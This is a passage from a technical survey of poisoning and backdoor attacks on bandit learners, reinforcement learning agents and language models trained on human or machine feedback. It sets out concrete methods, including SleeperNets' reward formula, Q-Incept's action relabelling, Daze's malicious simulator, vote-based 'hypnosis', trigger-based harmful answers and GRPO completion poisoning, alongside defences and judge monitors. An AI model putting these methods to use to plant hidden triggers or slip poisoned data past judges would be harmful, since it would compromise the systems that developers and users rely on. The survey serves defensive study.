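The additive guarantee doesn't apply to ε-greedy or UCB, so Jun and colleagues' attacks don't contradict it. In the earlier example, total tampering of about 2.2 makes an ε-greedy learner lose 0.2 in almost every round, or about 200,000 over a million rounds. If a robust learner's constant were 10, the same tampering would add at most 22 to its regret. To make this learner choose the worse article nearly every time, the attacker would need total tampering C of about 20,000, which grows in proportion to the length of the run.

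The two lines of work also measure tampering differently. According to Jun and colleagues, the attacker in Lykouris and colleagues' model has to prepare changes for all the options before the learner chooses, and C counts the largest change in each round even if the learner picks another option. If the learner explores at random, this attacker can't predict when it will pick article A, so they would have to lower the article's payoff by 0.3 in every round. The total change would then be 300,000 instead of about 2.2.

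*Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) covers learners that predict payoffs from d features of each option. It compares a weak measure of corruption with a strong one that never gives a larger total for the same attack. Under the strong measure, the best achievable regret over T rounds is roughly d√T + dC, where C is the total corruption. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the first term is 10,000 with 10 features and a million rounds. Corruption of 14, about ln T, adds 140, while corruption of 10,000 adds 100,000.

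The guarantee is therefore useful only if C is small compared with T. If attackers falsify a tenth of all clicks, C grows in proportion to T, and the guarantee no longer rules out losses in every round. Many of the algorithms also assume that each option's average honest payoff stays constant. The basic model has only one reward per round, for the option the learner chose. Fake users can submit several ratings for any option, so these guarantees may not cover them.

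Reinforcement learning is harder to protect, because an attacker who misleads an agent in one state may keep it from ever reaching others. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) cites earlier work on corruption-robust exploration and on training policies with corrupted data. The safety threshold that Zhang and colleagues derived limits the size of each change instead of the total, so it protects an agent against endless small changes, such as slightly biased sensor readings. It offers little protection where rewards are clicks, because one false click changes a reward by 1, 20 times the limit of 0.05 in the example above.

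## How do a few altered steps plant a hidden trigger in a reinforcement learning agent?

An attacker who can edit an agent's training experience can add a trigger to a small share of its observations and change the matching rewards or recorded actions. The agent learns to take an action the attacker chose whenever it sees the trigger, and otherwise behaves normally. The poisoned share is often below 0.5%, but agents train for so long that this usually means thousands or tens of thousands of steps. Most of these attacks require access to the training machine or the simulator, which few outsiders have.

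### Fixed rewards

*TrojDRL* (2019) describes backdoors which Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues believe were the first in deep reinforcement learning, where the agent's policy is a neural network. Their agents learned six Atari video games, including Breakout and Pong, from images of the screen. At regular intervals during training, the attacker stamps a patch of 3 × 3 pixels onto a corner of the image before the agent sees it. The attacker then sets the reward to 1 if the agent responds with the target action and to −1 if it does anything else. The attacker leaves all other steps unchanged.

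The attack needs the penalty as well as the bonus because the training method scores each action by its advantage:

advantage = total reward after the action − average total reward from the same situation

Suppose only the reward at the poisoned step matters. If the target action earns 1, the others earn −1 and the agent picks the target half the time, the average reward is 0. The target action then has an advantage of 1, so training makes it more likely. If every action earned 1, the average would also be 1, and the target action would have no advantage. In a stronger version of the attack, the attacker also forces the agent to take the target action at half of the poisoned steps, which guarantees enough examples.

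Poisoning 20,000 of 80 million steps (0.025%) was enough to make the agents play badly when the patch appeared. Without the patch, they played about as well as normal agents.

BadRL, which Cui and colleagues proposed in 2023, is designed to make each poisoned step more effective. The attacker first trains a separate network to estimate the Q-values of the victim's task, then poisons only the steps where the target action would do the most damage. The attacker also uses the agent's parameters to optimise the trigger's appearance. As Rathbun, Amato and Oprea point out in *SleeperNets* (2024), the method requires full access to both the victim's task and the agent. Choosing the most harmful steps can also backfire, because those are the steps where the agent has the strongest reason to take a different action.

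### Setting the reward after the episode

A fixed reward for the target action can be too small to outweigh the future rewards the agent loses by taking it. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step for as long as it survives, and the target action ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, surviving from the next step onwards is worth 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 99. When the trigger appears, the target action earns 1 and any other action earns −1 + 99 = 98, so the agent learns to ignore the trigger.

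A larger fixed reward would work in this example, but Rathbun and colleagues prove that no fixed reward works in every task. In some tasks, an agent that ignores the trigger once survives to see it many more times and can collect the reward then. Raising the reward therefore also raises the value of ignoring the first trigger. Rathbun and colleagues also construct a task in which the reward makes the agent prefer a slow route to a fast one, because a longer trip offers more chances to collect it. The agent's ordinary performance suffers, which its owner might notice.

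Their attack, SleeperNets, waits until the episode is over, so the attacker knows what followed each step. The attacker then picks random steps, adds the trigger to the recorded observations and sets the rewards. In the theoretical version, each poisoned step gets:

reward = (1 for the target action, 0 for any other) − γ × (value of the next state)

The subtraction cancels the rewards that come afterwards. In the example, ignoring the trigger now earns 0 − 99 + 99 = 0, and obeying it earns 1. The attacker also adjusts the reward of the preceding step so that the change doesn't affect how the agent values ordinary situations.

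Rathbun and colleagues prove that any optimal policy for the altered task always takes the target action when the trigger is present, and is also optimal for the original task when the trigger is absent. They assume that the trigger never occurs naturally, that training finds an optimal policy and that the attacker can make rewards as large as necessary.

The table shows their results. The last column gives the SleeperNets agent's return (total reward) when the trigger is absent, as a percentage of a clean agent's return, capped at 100%.

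| Task | Limit on poisoned steps | SleeperNets success | TrojDRL success | BadRL success | Ordinary return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.03% | 100% | 99.8% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Q*bert (video game) | 0.03% | 100% | 98.4% | 47.2% | 100% |
| Car Racing | 0.5% | 100% | 73.0% | 44.1% | 97.0% |
| Highway Merge (driving) | 0.5% | 100% | 57.2% | 0.2% | 99.0% |
| Safety Car (robotics) | 0.5% | 100% | 86.7% | 70.6% | 96.5% |
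| Bitcoin trading | 0.005% | 100% | 97.5% | 38.8% | 100% |

The comparison used weaker versions of the older attacks. TrojDRL could not force actions, and BadRL used a hand-made trigger instead of an optimised one.

Rathbun and colleagues report the share of training steps poisoned, not the number. A follow-up paper by the same team trained agents for 15 million steps in Breakout and Q*bert, 3 million in Safety Car and 100,000 in Highway Merge. At those lengths, the limits in the table come to 4,500 poisoned steps in Breakout and Q*bert, 15,000 in Safety Car and 500 in Highway Merge.

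Some attacks needed even fewer steps. In a separate Highway Merge test, SleeperNets succeeded 95.1% of the time with 0.25% of steps poisoned, which would be 250 steps, but only 1.1% of the time with 0.1%, which would be 100. In Breakout, the attack paused whenever its success rate was 100%, and the poisoning rate fell to 0.001%. If that is the average over 15 million steps, the attacker altered about 150 of them. These counts are as low as those in the language model experiments by Souly and colleagues, but the Highway Merge attack used rewards of 40 and −40 in a task where a whole episode normally earns about 15.

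### Staying within the normal range of rewards

Such rewards are easy to notice. In Q*bert, where ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, TrojDRL and SleeperNets produced rewards from about −5 to 6. Many training programs also clip rewards to a fixed range, which removes most of the attacker's influence. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2025) therefore introduces Q-Incept, an attack that works within the normal range.

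Q-Incept falsifies the record of what the agent did. The attacker trains a network on the agent's experience to estimate which of its actions were good. At some steps where the agent acted well, the attacker adds the trigger to the recorded observation and replaces the recorded action with the target action. The agent then learns from a record in which the target action led to a good outcome. The attacker also adds the trigger to some steps where the agent acted badly, leaving the action unchanged, so that the agent learns to associate other actions with bad outcomes when the trigger is present. The attacker changes the rewards at these steps to the highest or lowest it has seen so far.

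In the survival example, suppose the agent took the safe action and then went on to earn 99. If the attacker relabels that action as the target and sets its reward to 1, the target action appears to be worth 1 + 99 = 100. The attacker sets the immediate reward for ignoring the trigger to 0, so ignoring it is worth at most 0 + 99 = 99. The target action looks better, even though every reward stays between 0 and 1.

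The table shows results for all three attacks when each had to keep rewards within the normal range. CAGE-2 is a simulation in which the agent defends a computer network.

| Task | Training steps | Poisoned steps | Q-Incept success | SleeperNets success | TrojDRL success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 15 million | 45,000 (0.3%) | 100% | 55.6% | 22.5% |
| Frogger | 10 million | 30,000 (0.3%) | 100% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
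| Pacman | 40 million | 120,000 (0.3%) | 100% | 11.3% | 13.5% |
| Breakout | 15 million | 15,000 (0.1%) | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Safety Car | 3 million | 3,000 (0.1%) | 100% | 87.0% | 54.0% |
| CAGE-2 | 5 million | 50,000 (1%) | 93.2% | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Highway Merge | 100,000 | 10,000 (10%) | 61.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

The counts for Q-Incept are slightly too high, because it starts only after the first 4% to 10% of training.

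At a rate of 0.3%, Pacman had four times as many poisoned steps as Frogger, while Highway Merge, at 10%, had only a third as many as Frogger. None of these attacks used a small number of poisoned steps. Cutting the number to a third lowered the success rate to 89.5% in Frogger and 60.1% in Pacman. In Q*bert, the attack still succeeded 98.3% of the time with 4,500 poisoned steps, but only 21.1% of the time with 1,500. Safety Car was the easiest to attack with so few, with a 100% success rate at 1,500. Rathbun and colleagues varied the poisoning rate but not the length of training for each task, so their results don't show whether a longer run would require more poisoned steps.

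The two hardest tasks were Highway Merge and CAGE-2. In Highway Merge, rewards are always positive, so the attacker can't punish the agent for ignoring the trigger. Agents also learn the task quickly, which gives the attacker little time to learn which actions are good. When Rathbun and colleagues gave the attacker a fully trained network to identify good actions, success rose from 61.6% to 93.4%. In CAGE-2, the target action was to do nothing, which is never a good choice there. The attack succeeded 100% of the time when the attacker poisoned 1.5% of the steps, or 75,000, but success stayed below 5% without the false actions.

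Q-Incept had little effect on ordinary play in most tests. In one test that used a different learning algorithm, a clean Q*bert agent scored 13,724 on average and a poisoned one scored 14,092, a difference within the normal variation between runs.

### A robot that the attacker can only partly deceive

In most of these simulations, the attacker could put the trigger in everything the agent observed. A physical robot often has several sensors, and an attacker may be able to influence only one. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, studied this with a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot that navigates with a camera and LiDAR, a laser sensor that measures distances. The trigger is a printed patch on the floor, which changes the camera image but not the distance readings. Because the patch appears alongside different distance readings in different places,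 the robot may not respond to a trigger it learned under other conditions.

During training in a simulator, Huang and colleagues' attack uses an image generator to produce many versions of the patch, varying in size, angle and brightness. The attacker adds patches to the 5% of steps with the largest advantages, positive or negative, since these affect learning the most. The researchers then placed a printed patch on the real robot's route to try to make the robot turn, stop or drive at an obstacle.

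| Attack | Robot reaches its goal without the patch | Robot follows the attacker's command with the patch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | – |
| TrojDRL | 85.6% | 34.5% |
| BadRL | 87.3% | 57.0% |
| SleeperNets | 88.7% | 21.3% |
| Huang and colleagues' attack | 89.1% | 83.5% |

SleeperNets was the best of the three older attacks in simulation but the worst on the robot, so success in a video game is weak evidence of success with physical sensors. The poisoned share, 5%, was also much higher than in most of the games. If each of the 200 rounds of fine-tuning had 2,000 steps, that would be 20,000 poisoned steps.

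Huang and colleagues describe an attacker who can only add patches to some of the training images. But their method also trains the policy directly towards the target action at the poisoned steps. This requires changing the training program, which someone who only leaves printed patches near a robot couldn't do.

### Who could alter an agent's training

Observations and rewards pass between the simulator and the training program, so an attacker normally has to control one of them. The table shows what different people could change.

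| Attacker | Observations | Rewards | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company that trains the agent for a client | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An intruder on the training machine | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A supplier of the simulator | Yes | Only if the simulator calculates them | Can carry out a different action from the one the agent chose |
| Another player | Only through their own moves | Only through their own moves | No |
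| Someone near a robot | Part of what its sensors detect | Usually not | No |

SleeperNets and Q-Incept suit the first two attackers, who can edit completed episodes. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) say in *Beware Untrusted Simulators* that such attacks often require malware that can access the training machine's memory. An intruder with that much control might be able to replace the finished agent instead, although poisoned training data may be harder to trace.

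A malicious simulator is a more plausible route, because developers often use simulators written by others. But widely used robotics simulators such as MuJoCo and PyBullet only receive actions and return the next state, and the developer's own program calculates the rewards. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues therefore designed Daze, an attack that doesn't need to see or change the rewards. The simulator occasionally shows the trigger. If the agent then chooses the target action, the simulator carries out a sensible action instead. If the agent chooses any other action, the simulator ignores its choices for several steps and carries out random actions. Random actions earn less than sensible ones in almost any useful task, so the agent learns to choose the target action when it sees the trigger. In one demonstration, a backdoored physical robot accelerated at a junction when it saw the trigger and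 crashed.

Other players usually have less power. In *BACKDOORL* (2021), an opponent in a competitive game activates a backdoor with a particular sequence of legal moves, but the attacker needs full control of training to plant it. Liu and colleagues (2025), as described in *Plan2Cleanse* (2026), plant backdoors through legitimate interactions with agents or environment components that the attacker supplies. A developer who trains against an opponent downloaded from the internet could be exposed to this attack.

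Some developers train agents on stored records of past behaviour instead of a live simulator. *BAFFLE* (2022) studies backdoors in such datasets, and notes that attacks on online agents often assume the attacker can hack the environment or manipulate training. An attacker who publishes a dataset doesn't need that access. An ordinary customer of a finished robot or game cannot edit its training observations and rewards unless the developer trains on customers' data.

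### Limits on rewards and cleaned inputs

The simplest defence is to reject or clip rewards that the task could not have produced. In Highway Merge, clipping reduced SleeperNets' success rate from 100% to 1.5%, even though the attacker poisoned 20 times as many steps in the test with clipping. In Breakout, however, both older attacks still worked almost every time under the reward limits. Limits also don't stop Q-Incept, which stays within them, or Daze, which doesn't change rewards.

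Another defence, which Bharti and colleagues published in 2022, cleans each observation before the agent sees it. The defender collects clean observations, calculates the main ways they vary and removes any other variation from new observations. A white square in the corner of a Breakout screen disappears, because nothing in clean play looks like it.

This cleaning method doesn't work if the trigger resembles ordinary play. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, repeated TrojDRL's attack on Breakout but used a missing tile in the game's wall as the trigger. Tiles often go missing in Breakout, though the game's rules make this particular gap practically impossible. The cleaning method ran for several days, longer than the agent's training, and left the trigger in place.

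An attacker who knows about the cleaning can plan for it. With an ordinary trigger, cleaning cut Q-Incept's success rate in Q*bert to 18% while the agent still played well. The attacker then ran the same cleaning method on the trigger and trained the agent to recognise what was left. No setting of the defence could then stop the attack without ruining the agent's play.

### Watching the agent at work

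A defender can look for the trigger's effect inside the network instead of the trigger itself. Vyas and colleagues trained an agent to cross a grid while avoiding squares of lava, with a backdoor that made it walk into the lava when the lava squares formed a cross. The researchers recorded the activity of 64 neurons over 10,000 clean episodes and trained simple detectors to flag unusual activity. The detectors caught up to 92% of the episodes that contained a trigger, with 3% false positives.

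If the trigger is rare, most alarms will be false. For example, if it appears in 100 of 100,000 episodes, the detector catches about 92 of these but also raises about 3,000 false alarms. That may be acceptable if an alarm only makes a robot pause, but it is a lot of work if a person has to take over each time. The test also used one small grid world, and the backdoor rewards resembled TrojDRL's. Vyas and colleagues did not test the detectors against SleeperNets or Q-Incept, or against an attacker who trains the agent to keep its neural activity normal.

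In *BehaviorGuard*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) monitor the agent's actions instead. Their method measures how far the agent's action probabilities drift from their usual pattern and suppresses suspicious actions as they happen. They report that it beats earlier defences against several attacks, in both single-agent and multi-agent tasks. *Plan2Cleanse* also defends the trained agent, using Monte Carlo planning, which simulates possible sequences of actions. An advantage of defending after training is that the defence doesn't depend on how the attacker planted the backdoor. *Plan2Cleanse* mentions an attack that changes a trained agent's parameters directly, without using any data, so checks on training data could not detect it.

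### Retraining and prevention

Defenders can also continue training the agent on clean experience, but *BACKDOORL* reports that this did not completely remove its backdoor. As with other models, the likely reason is that clean experience almost never contains the trigger. Retraining also requires computing power and a trusted simulator, which a customer who bought a finished agent may not have.

| Defence | Attacks in the tests | Result |
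|---|---|---|
| Limits on rewards | TrojDRL, SleeperNets and Q-Incept | Greatly weakened the first two in most tasks, but Q-Incept still worked |
| Cleaned observations | TrojDRL with simple and disguised triggers; Q-Incept | Removed simple triggers but missed disguised ones |
| Detection from neural activity | A backdoor with rewards similar to TrojDRL's | Caught up to 92% of triggered episodes |
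| Retraining on clean experience | BACKDOORL | Did not completely remove the backdoor |

Hand-made triggers may also make defences look better than they are. *TooBadRL* (2025) optimises when the trigger appears during training, which part of the observation it changes and by how much. It reports success rates of 97% to almost 100% on four control tasks, and that its triggers resist common detection and removal methods. None of the defences in the table offers the kind of proof a certified defence does.

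The SleeperNets and Q-Incept papers both recommend isolating training systems so that intruders can't reach the data. This wouldn't stop Daze, because the developer installs the malicious simulator. A developer could instead run the same states and actions through a second, trusted simulator and compare the results. Under Daze, the malicious simulator carries out actions that the agent did not choose, so the results should differ after a trigger. The comparison would reveal this only if it included some of the rare steps on which the trigger appears.

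## Can a few users or machines poison a language model trained on feedback?

A user who can only write prompts and vote on the answers can use 100 to 200 ratings to make a small language model favour a false statement in multiple-choice tests. 200 ratings were also enough to make the model write insecure code, but getting it to state an invented fact in its own words took thousands of ratings and rarely worked. When several machines train models together by sharing answers, one malicious machine in four can spread unwanted behaviour to the others within about 50 rounds.

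### How ratings train a model

The older method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two stages. Developers first train a reward model, a separate network that gives each answer a score. They fit the scores to people's choices between pairs of answers, using this formula:

probability that a person prefers A to B = σ(score of A − score of B)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50% and a difference of 1 gives about 73%. In the second stage, the language model learns to write answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

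Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. Let an answer's gain be the logarithm of its current probability divided by its probability under the original model. For each comparison, training lowers this loss:

−log σ(β × (gain of the preferred answer − gain of the rejected answer))

The developer chooses the number β. A related method, KTO, needs only single answers, each rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It raises the gain of answers that people liked and lowers the gain of those they disliked.

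### Attackers who can edit the comparisons

In 2023, Rando and Tramèr used poisoned comparisons to plant a backdoor that made a model answer harmful requests whenever a trigger such as "SUDO" appeared. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) added new comparisons to the dataset. *PoisonBench* (2024) is a benchmark for such attacks. Pathmanathan and colleagues (2024) found DPO easier to poison than the two-stage method. In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) report that poisoning 1% to 5% of the data was enough in several of these early attacks.

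A fixed trigger like "SUDO" is easy to spot, and ordinary users would never type it. Dutta and colleagues instead wanted a model to give harmful answers to violent requests whenever the user expressed anger, in any wording. They used GPT-4.1 to write over 5,000 angry sentences, grouped similar ones and took the most typical sentence from each group. They then added these sentences to violent requests in the preference data and swapped the labels so that the harmful answer was marked as preferred.

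The table shows how often the resulting Llama-3.1-8B models gave a harmful answer when a violent request came with an angry sentence that was not in the training data.

| Triggers in the poisoned comparisons | 1% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| "SUDO" | 47.8% | 51.2% |
| Angry sentences picked at random | 62.4% | 63.4% |
| Typical angry sentences | 71.7% | 85.6% |

The attack used 100 different sentences at 1% and 2,000 at 10%. The random sentences are the fairer comparison, since nobody designed the "SUDO" backdoor to respond to anger. The models also gave harmful answers to about 24% of normal inputs at 1% and 28% at 10%, so the backdoor probably doesn't account for every success in the table. In a dataset of 40,000 comparisons, 1% would be 400.

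This attacker can edit prompts and labels, as a dishonest annotator or data supplier might. An ordinary user of a chatbot can't.

### How many comparisons force a chosen behaviour

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, calculate how many comparisons an attacker must add to make a model adopt a particular policy. They study simple models that give each answer a fixed list of features and learn only how to weight them. If the attacker supplies all the data, DPO needs roughly this many comparisons:

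(λ / 0.28) × (distance between the original and target weights)²

Here λ is the strength of a penalty that pulls the weights back towards the original model. If λ is 1, a distance of 10 takes about 360 comparisons and a distance of 20 takes about 1,440.

Nika and colleagues prove that an attacker can poison a dataset that also contains honest data by adding a number of comparisons roughly proportional to the size of the honest dataset. They don't prove that the attacker needs that many. Their minimum for DPO falls as the honest dataset grows and eventually becomes too low to rule out any attack, so these theorems don't settle whether a fixed number could be enough. The theorems also assume that the attacker knows the whole system and can write a pair of answers with any desired difference in features.

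*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* covers an attacker who can only flip existing labels. With the same kind of simple model, each comparison pushes the weights with a strength of β × (1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives the recorded choice. If p is 0.9 for an honest label, that label pushes with a strength of 0.1β. Flipping it lowers p to 0.1, so the false label pushes with a strength of 0.9β in the opposite direction. The total change is β, whatever the value of p.

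In this analysis, the features of two answers can differ by at most 2, so one flip changes the total push by at most 2β. If the honest data push away from the target policy with a total strength of G, the attacker needs at least G/(2β) flips. With a β of 0.1 and a G of 10, that is 50 flips.

G grows with the dataset if the honest comparisons are relevant to the behaviour that the attacker wants to change. Otherwise, G stays the same, and a fixed number of flips could be enough, as with the backdoor triggers discussed earlier.

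The minimum of 50 also requires every flip to push in exactly the same direction. If the flips all pushed at right angles to each other, their combined strength would grow only with the square root of their number, and the attacker would need at least 2,500.

The paper tests two algorithms for choosing which labels to flip, using data from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. Both worked, but the tests were small and each had a known solution. The researchers first picked 7 of 50 comparisons in one test and 10 of 401 in another, and set the target to the result of flipping their labels. The algorithms then had to find those comparisons. These tests provide little evidence about how many flips would make a large language model do something harmful.

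### A user who can only prompt and vote

Most users can't edit comparisons or write the model's answers. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied what a user can do with only prompts and votes.

The attacker asks the model to flip a coin and reply with one of two statements, one true and one false. The attacker then upvotes the reply if it is false and downvotes it if it is true. The coin flip matters because the model has to produce the false statement before the attacker can upvote it, but if the model always produced it, the upvote would change the model very little. In tests of the prompt, GPT-5 gave the false statement 43% of the time. Two models with 7 billion parameters, Qwen 2.5 and Zephyr, gave it 47% and 68% of the time.

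Hillel and colleagues mixed ratings of this kind with ordinary preference data and trained Zephyr on the mixture, mostly with KTO. One attack aimed to teach the model that an invented animal, the "wag", lives in African jungles. Another spread false financial news, such as a 9% fall in the S&P 500 share index. A third rewarded code that skips a standard security check when it connects to a website. The test prompts contained no coin flip.

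| Goal | Type of test | Poisoned ratings | All ratings | Model gives the attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | Multiple choice | 200 | 2,000 | 65% (5% before) |
| False news | Multiple choice | 200 | 2,000 | 80.7% (34% before) |
| False news | Multiple choice | 100 | 10,100 | 73% (34% before) |
| Insecure code | Multiple choice | 200 | 2,000 | 53% |
| Insecure code | Open-ended | 200 | 2,000 | 60% |
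| False facts | Open-ended | 5,000 | 10,000 | 16% |
| Invented animal, trained with DPO | Multiple choice | 200 | 2,000 | 11% |
| Invented animal, trained with DPO | Open-ended | 200 | 2,000 | 5% |

The third row is the strongest evidence that a small number of users could matter. With about 1% of the ratings poisoned, the attack's success rate fell only from 80.7% to 73%. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned ratings matters more than their share, as Souly and colleagues found in pretraining. They argue that honest ratings of unrelated answers do little to counteract the false ones. The model's score on a short test of general knowledge stayed about the same.

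The multiple-choice questions had two options, however, so random guessing would pick the invented animal 50% of the time. Before the attack, the model almost never chose the animal. When the attacker's prompts contained only the coin flip, it chose the animal 51% of the time, which is about chance. The rate reached 65% only when the attacker also ended each prompt with the question "What is a Wag?"

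The attack mostly failed to plant false facts when the model was asked open-ended questions, which are closer to how people use a chatbot. With up to 2,000 poisoned ratings in a set of 5,000, the model went back to its original answers. Even when half of 10,000 ratings were poisoned, only 16% of its answers contained the false claims. Part of the difference may come from the training, because the models for the open-ended tests were trained with a fifth of the learning rate and three passes over the data instead of one.

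Hillel and colleagues also tested an attacker who could write the false answers directly into the training data, without a coin flip. With 200 poisoned samples in 2,000, the model chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions and repeated it in 93% of open-ended answers. Preference training can therefore teach a model false facts. An ordinary user has more difficulty because the model learns to give the false statement after a strange prompt, and this carries over only weakly to normal questions. Insecure code may be easier to induce because the model can already write it, and training only has to make it do so more often.

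The results under DPO were also much weaker than under KTO, although Hillel and colleagues describe the two as comparable.

### What this shows about deployed chatbots

These experiments show that a company shouldn't treat votes as harmless just because users can't write the answers. Hillel and colleagues note that OpenAI has trained on user feedback, citing its account of a 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. But they did not attack a live service. They used a program to assemble the poisoned ratings and tested the attack on small models that anyone can download.

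A real attacker would face obstacles that the experiments left out. The company might use only a sample of its ratings. If it kept one in a hundred, the attacker would have to submit about 10,000 to get 100 into the training data. The company might also discard ratings from suspicious accounts, and an account that sends 100 coin-flip prompts about the same animal would be easy to notice. Or it might train a reward model on the users' ratings along with the judgements of paid raters.

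The topic also matters. Hardly any honest users ask about a wag, but many ask about the stock market, and their ratings would counteract false news if they noticed the error. The ordinary data in these experiments came from a general-purpose dataset, so the experiments don't measure how strong this effect would be.

### When other machines write the answers

For mathematics and programming, developers can often replace human judgement with a program that checks the answer. A common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several completions for the same prompt, and the program gives each one a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Each completion then gets an advantage:

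advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group

As with the agents in the previous section, training makes completions with a positive advantage more likely. Generating the completions takes a lot of computing, but they are only text and easy to send, so several machines can share the work. Each machine can then train its own copy of the model on the completions from all of them.

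In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) describe what they believe are the first attacks on this arrangement. The attacks work because every token in a completion gets the same advantage. If a malicious machine sends a correct solution that starts with an irrelevant phrase, training rewards the phrase as much as the arithmetic.

Suppose four machines, one of them malicious, each write 3 of the 12 completions for a prompt. The malicious machine sends three correct solutions that contain the phrase, and the honest machines send the other nine completions, which don't contain it.

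| Correct honest completions | Average reward | Advantage of a correct completion | Share of correct completions with the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 9 | 0.25 | 1.73 | 100% |
| 3 of 9 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 6 of 9 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 33% |
| 9 of 9 | 1.00 | 0 | 25% |

The attack is strongest early in training, when honest machines rarely solve the problem and the only correct completions contain the phrase. When every completion in a group is correct, each one's advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group.

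An attacker can do more damage if each machine chooses its own prompts and writes the whole group of completions. The combined push of the poisoned completions is then their share of the group, p, times their advantage, and this product equals √(p × (1 − p)). It peaks at 0.5, when half the group is poisoned and the other half is deliberately wrong answers, and is still 0.4 when only a fifth is poisoned.

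Blagoev and colleagues trained four models with 1.5 billion parameters each, one of them on a malicious machine, and repeated each experiment five times. Every round used 32 prompts with 12 completions each, so the malicious machine supplied 96 of the 384 completions.

| Attack | What the malicious machine sends | Effect on the honest models |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase | Correct solutions that begin with "All hail to the thief" | Phrase in almost 100% of completions after about 40 rounds |
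| False arithmetic | Solutions that state 2 + 2 = 5 or 2 × 2 = 5 but still end with the right answer | About 90% success |
| Code | Working programs that import the attacker's software library | Just over 50% success |
| Long answers | The longest correct solutions the model can produce | Completions more than twice as long |

The attacker who spread false arithmetic kept the reward by using the correct sum in later steps. The honest models sometimes used the false result, 5, in those steps, so they got more of these problems wrong. The attacker with the software library could add harmful code to it after developers released the trained model. Long answers would make the model more expensive to run.

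These attacks required few machines but many samples. Forty rounds of the phrase attack, for example, come to 3,840 poisoned completions. The attacks also worked on models with 3 billion parameters, although most took longer.

The results depend on the malicious share of the completions, so two malicious machines out of eight would have the same effect as one out of four. When all the machines answered the same prompts, the phrase attack weakened as this share shrank and eventually failed. The false-arithmetic attack weakened very little, because its attacker wrote whole groups of completions, which contained no honest answers to compete with. A project that lets strangers join would therefore be safer if it had several machines answer each prompt.

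Keeping the correct answers secret doesn't stop the attack. Blagoev and colleagues had the malicious machine write many solutions and use the most common final answer, and the attack worked about as well. They knew of a few test deployments of this kind of training, but no active system that paid its participants.

### Checking shared completions

If all the machines run identical copies of the model, an honest machine can check whether that model could have written a completion. At each position, it looks up the 50 most probable next tokens and rejects the completion if the actual token is not among them. This check takes little compute, and it stopped the phrase and code attacks. It missed the false arithmetic because "5" is a plausible token after "2 + 2 =". It also missed the long answers because the model had written them.

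If every machine also published its random seed and used software that gives identical results on any machine, the others could repeat its calculation and detect any change. Blagoev and colleagues suggested this but did not build it. Neither kind of check suits a network whose participants run different models.

A second defence uses another language model as a judge, which scores each completion 1 if it looks acceptable or 0 if it contains anything false or irrelevant. The training program multiplies the usual reward by this score, so a correct answer with an unwanted phrase gets no reward. In training, the judge stopped the phrase and code attacks completely. The false arithmetic spread for about 50 rounds before the honest models unlearned it.

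The table shows how often different judges accepted each kind of completion.

| Judge | False arithmetic | Unwanted phrase | Honest solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, explains its criticism first | 1.5% | 3.8% | 74.8% |
| 14 billion parameters, gives only a verdict | 19.4% | 86% | 95% |
| 7 billion parameters, explains first | 7.4% | 38% | 83.2% |
| 32 billion parameters, explains first | 1.2% | 37% | 96% |

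The judge that caught the most poison also rejected a quarter of the good solutions. It was about nine times the size of the models being trained and had to process every completion, which adds a lot of computation. The largest judge often missed the phrase, perhaps because it mainly evaluated the mathematics. Using the trained model as its own judge failed because the model learned to accept everything.

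No judge stopped the long answers, which were correct and relevant. A length limit would help, but it has to suit the task, since some problems need long solutions. None of the attackers in these tests tried to fool a defence, but Blagoev and colleagues note that an attacker might add text that persuades the judge to approve a completion.

### Limiting and cleaning preference data

Limiting each user's influence would make the voting attack harder, much as clipping makes attacks harder in federated learning. If a service counted at most five ratings per account on any one subject, an attacker would need 20 accounts to get 100 poisoned ratings counted on that subject. The limit helps only if accounts are hard to create, and it would also discard some honest feedback from the most active users.

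A service could also ignore ratings when the answer mainly repeats text from the prompt. The false statement about the wag appeared word for word in the attacker's prompt, so this filter would catch the attack in its published form. But it would also remove honest ratings of edited or corrected text, and an attacker could ask for the false statement less directly. Hillel and colleagues did not test either defence.

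Existing backdoor defences did little against the angry triggers. Dutta and colleagues tried six of them on a model with 1 billion parameters, trained on data that was 10% poisoned. Without a defence, the attack succeeded on 75.8% of new angry sentences. Five defences left the success rate above 70%, and the sixth, which merges the poisoned model with others, reduced it to 53.2%. GPT-5.2 was better at finding poisoned samples when it was given more information about the trigger, but a defender usually wouldn't know that the trigger was anger.

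Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, look inside the reward model instead. They train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates the reward model's internal activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. People can often tell what a single feature responds to. One of them, for example, responded to text that promotes harm or discrimination. Shi and colleagues selected 32 features related to safety and used them to score each comparison:

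score = safety of the preferred answer − safety of the rejected answer

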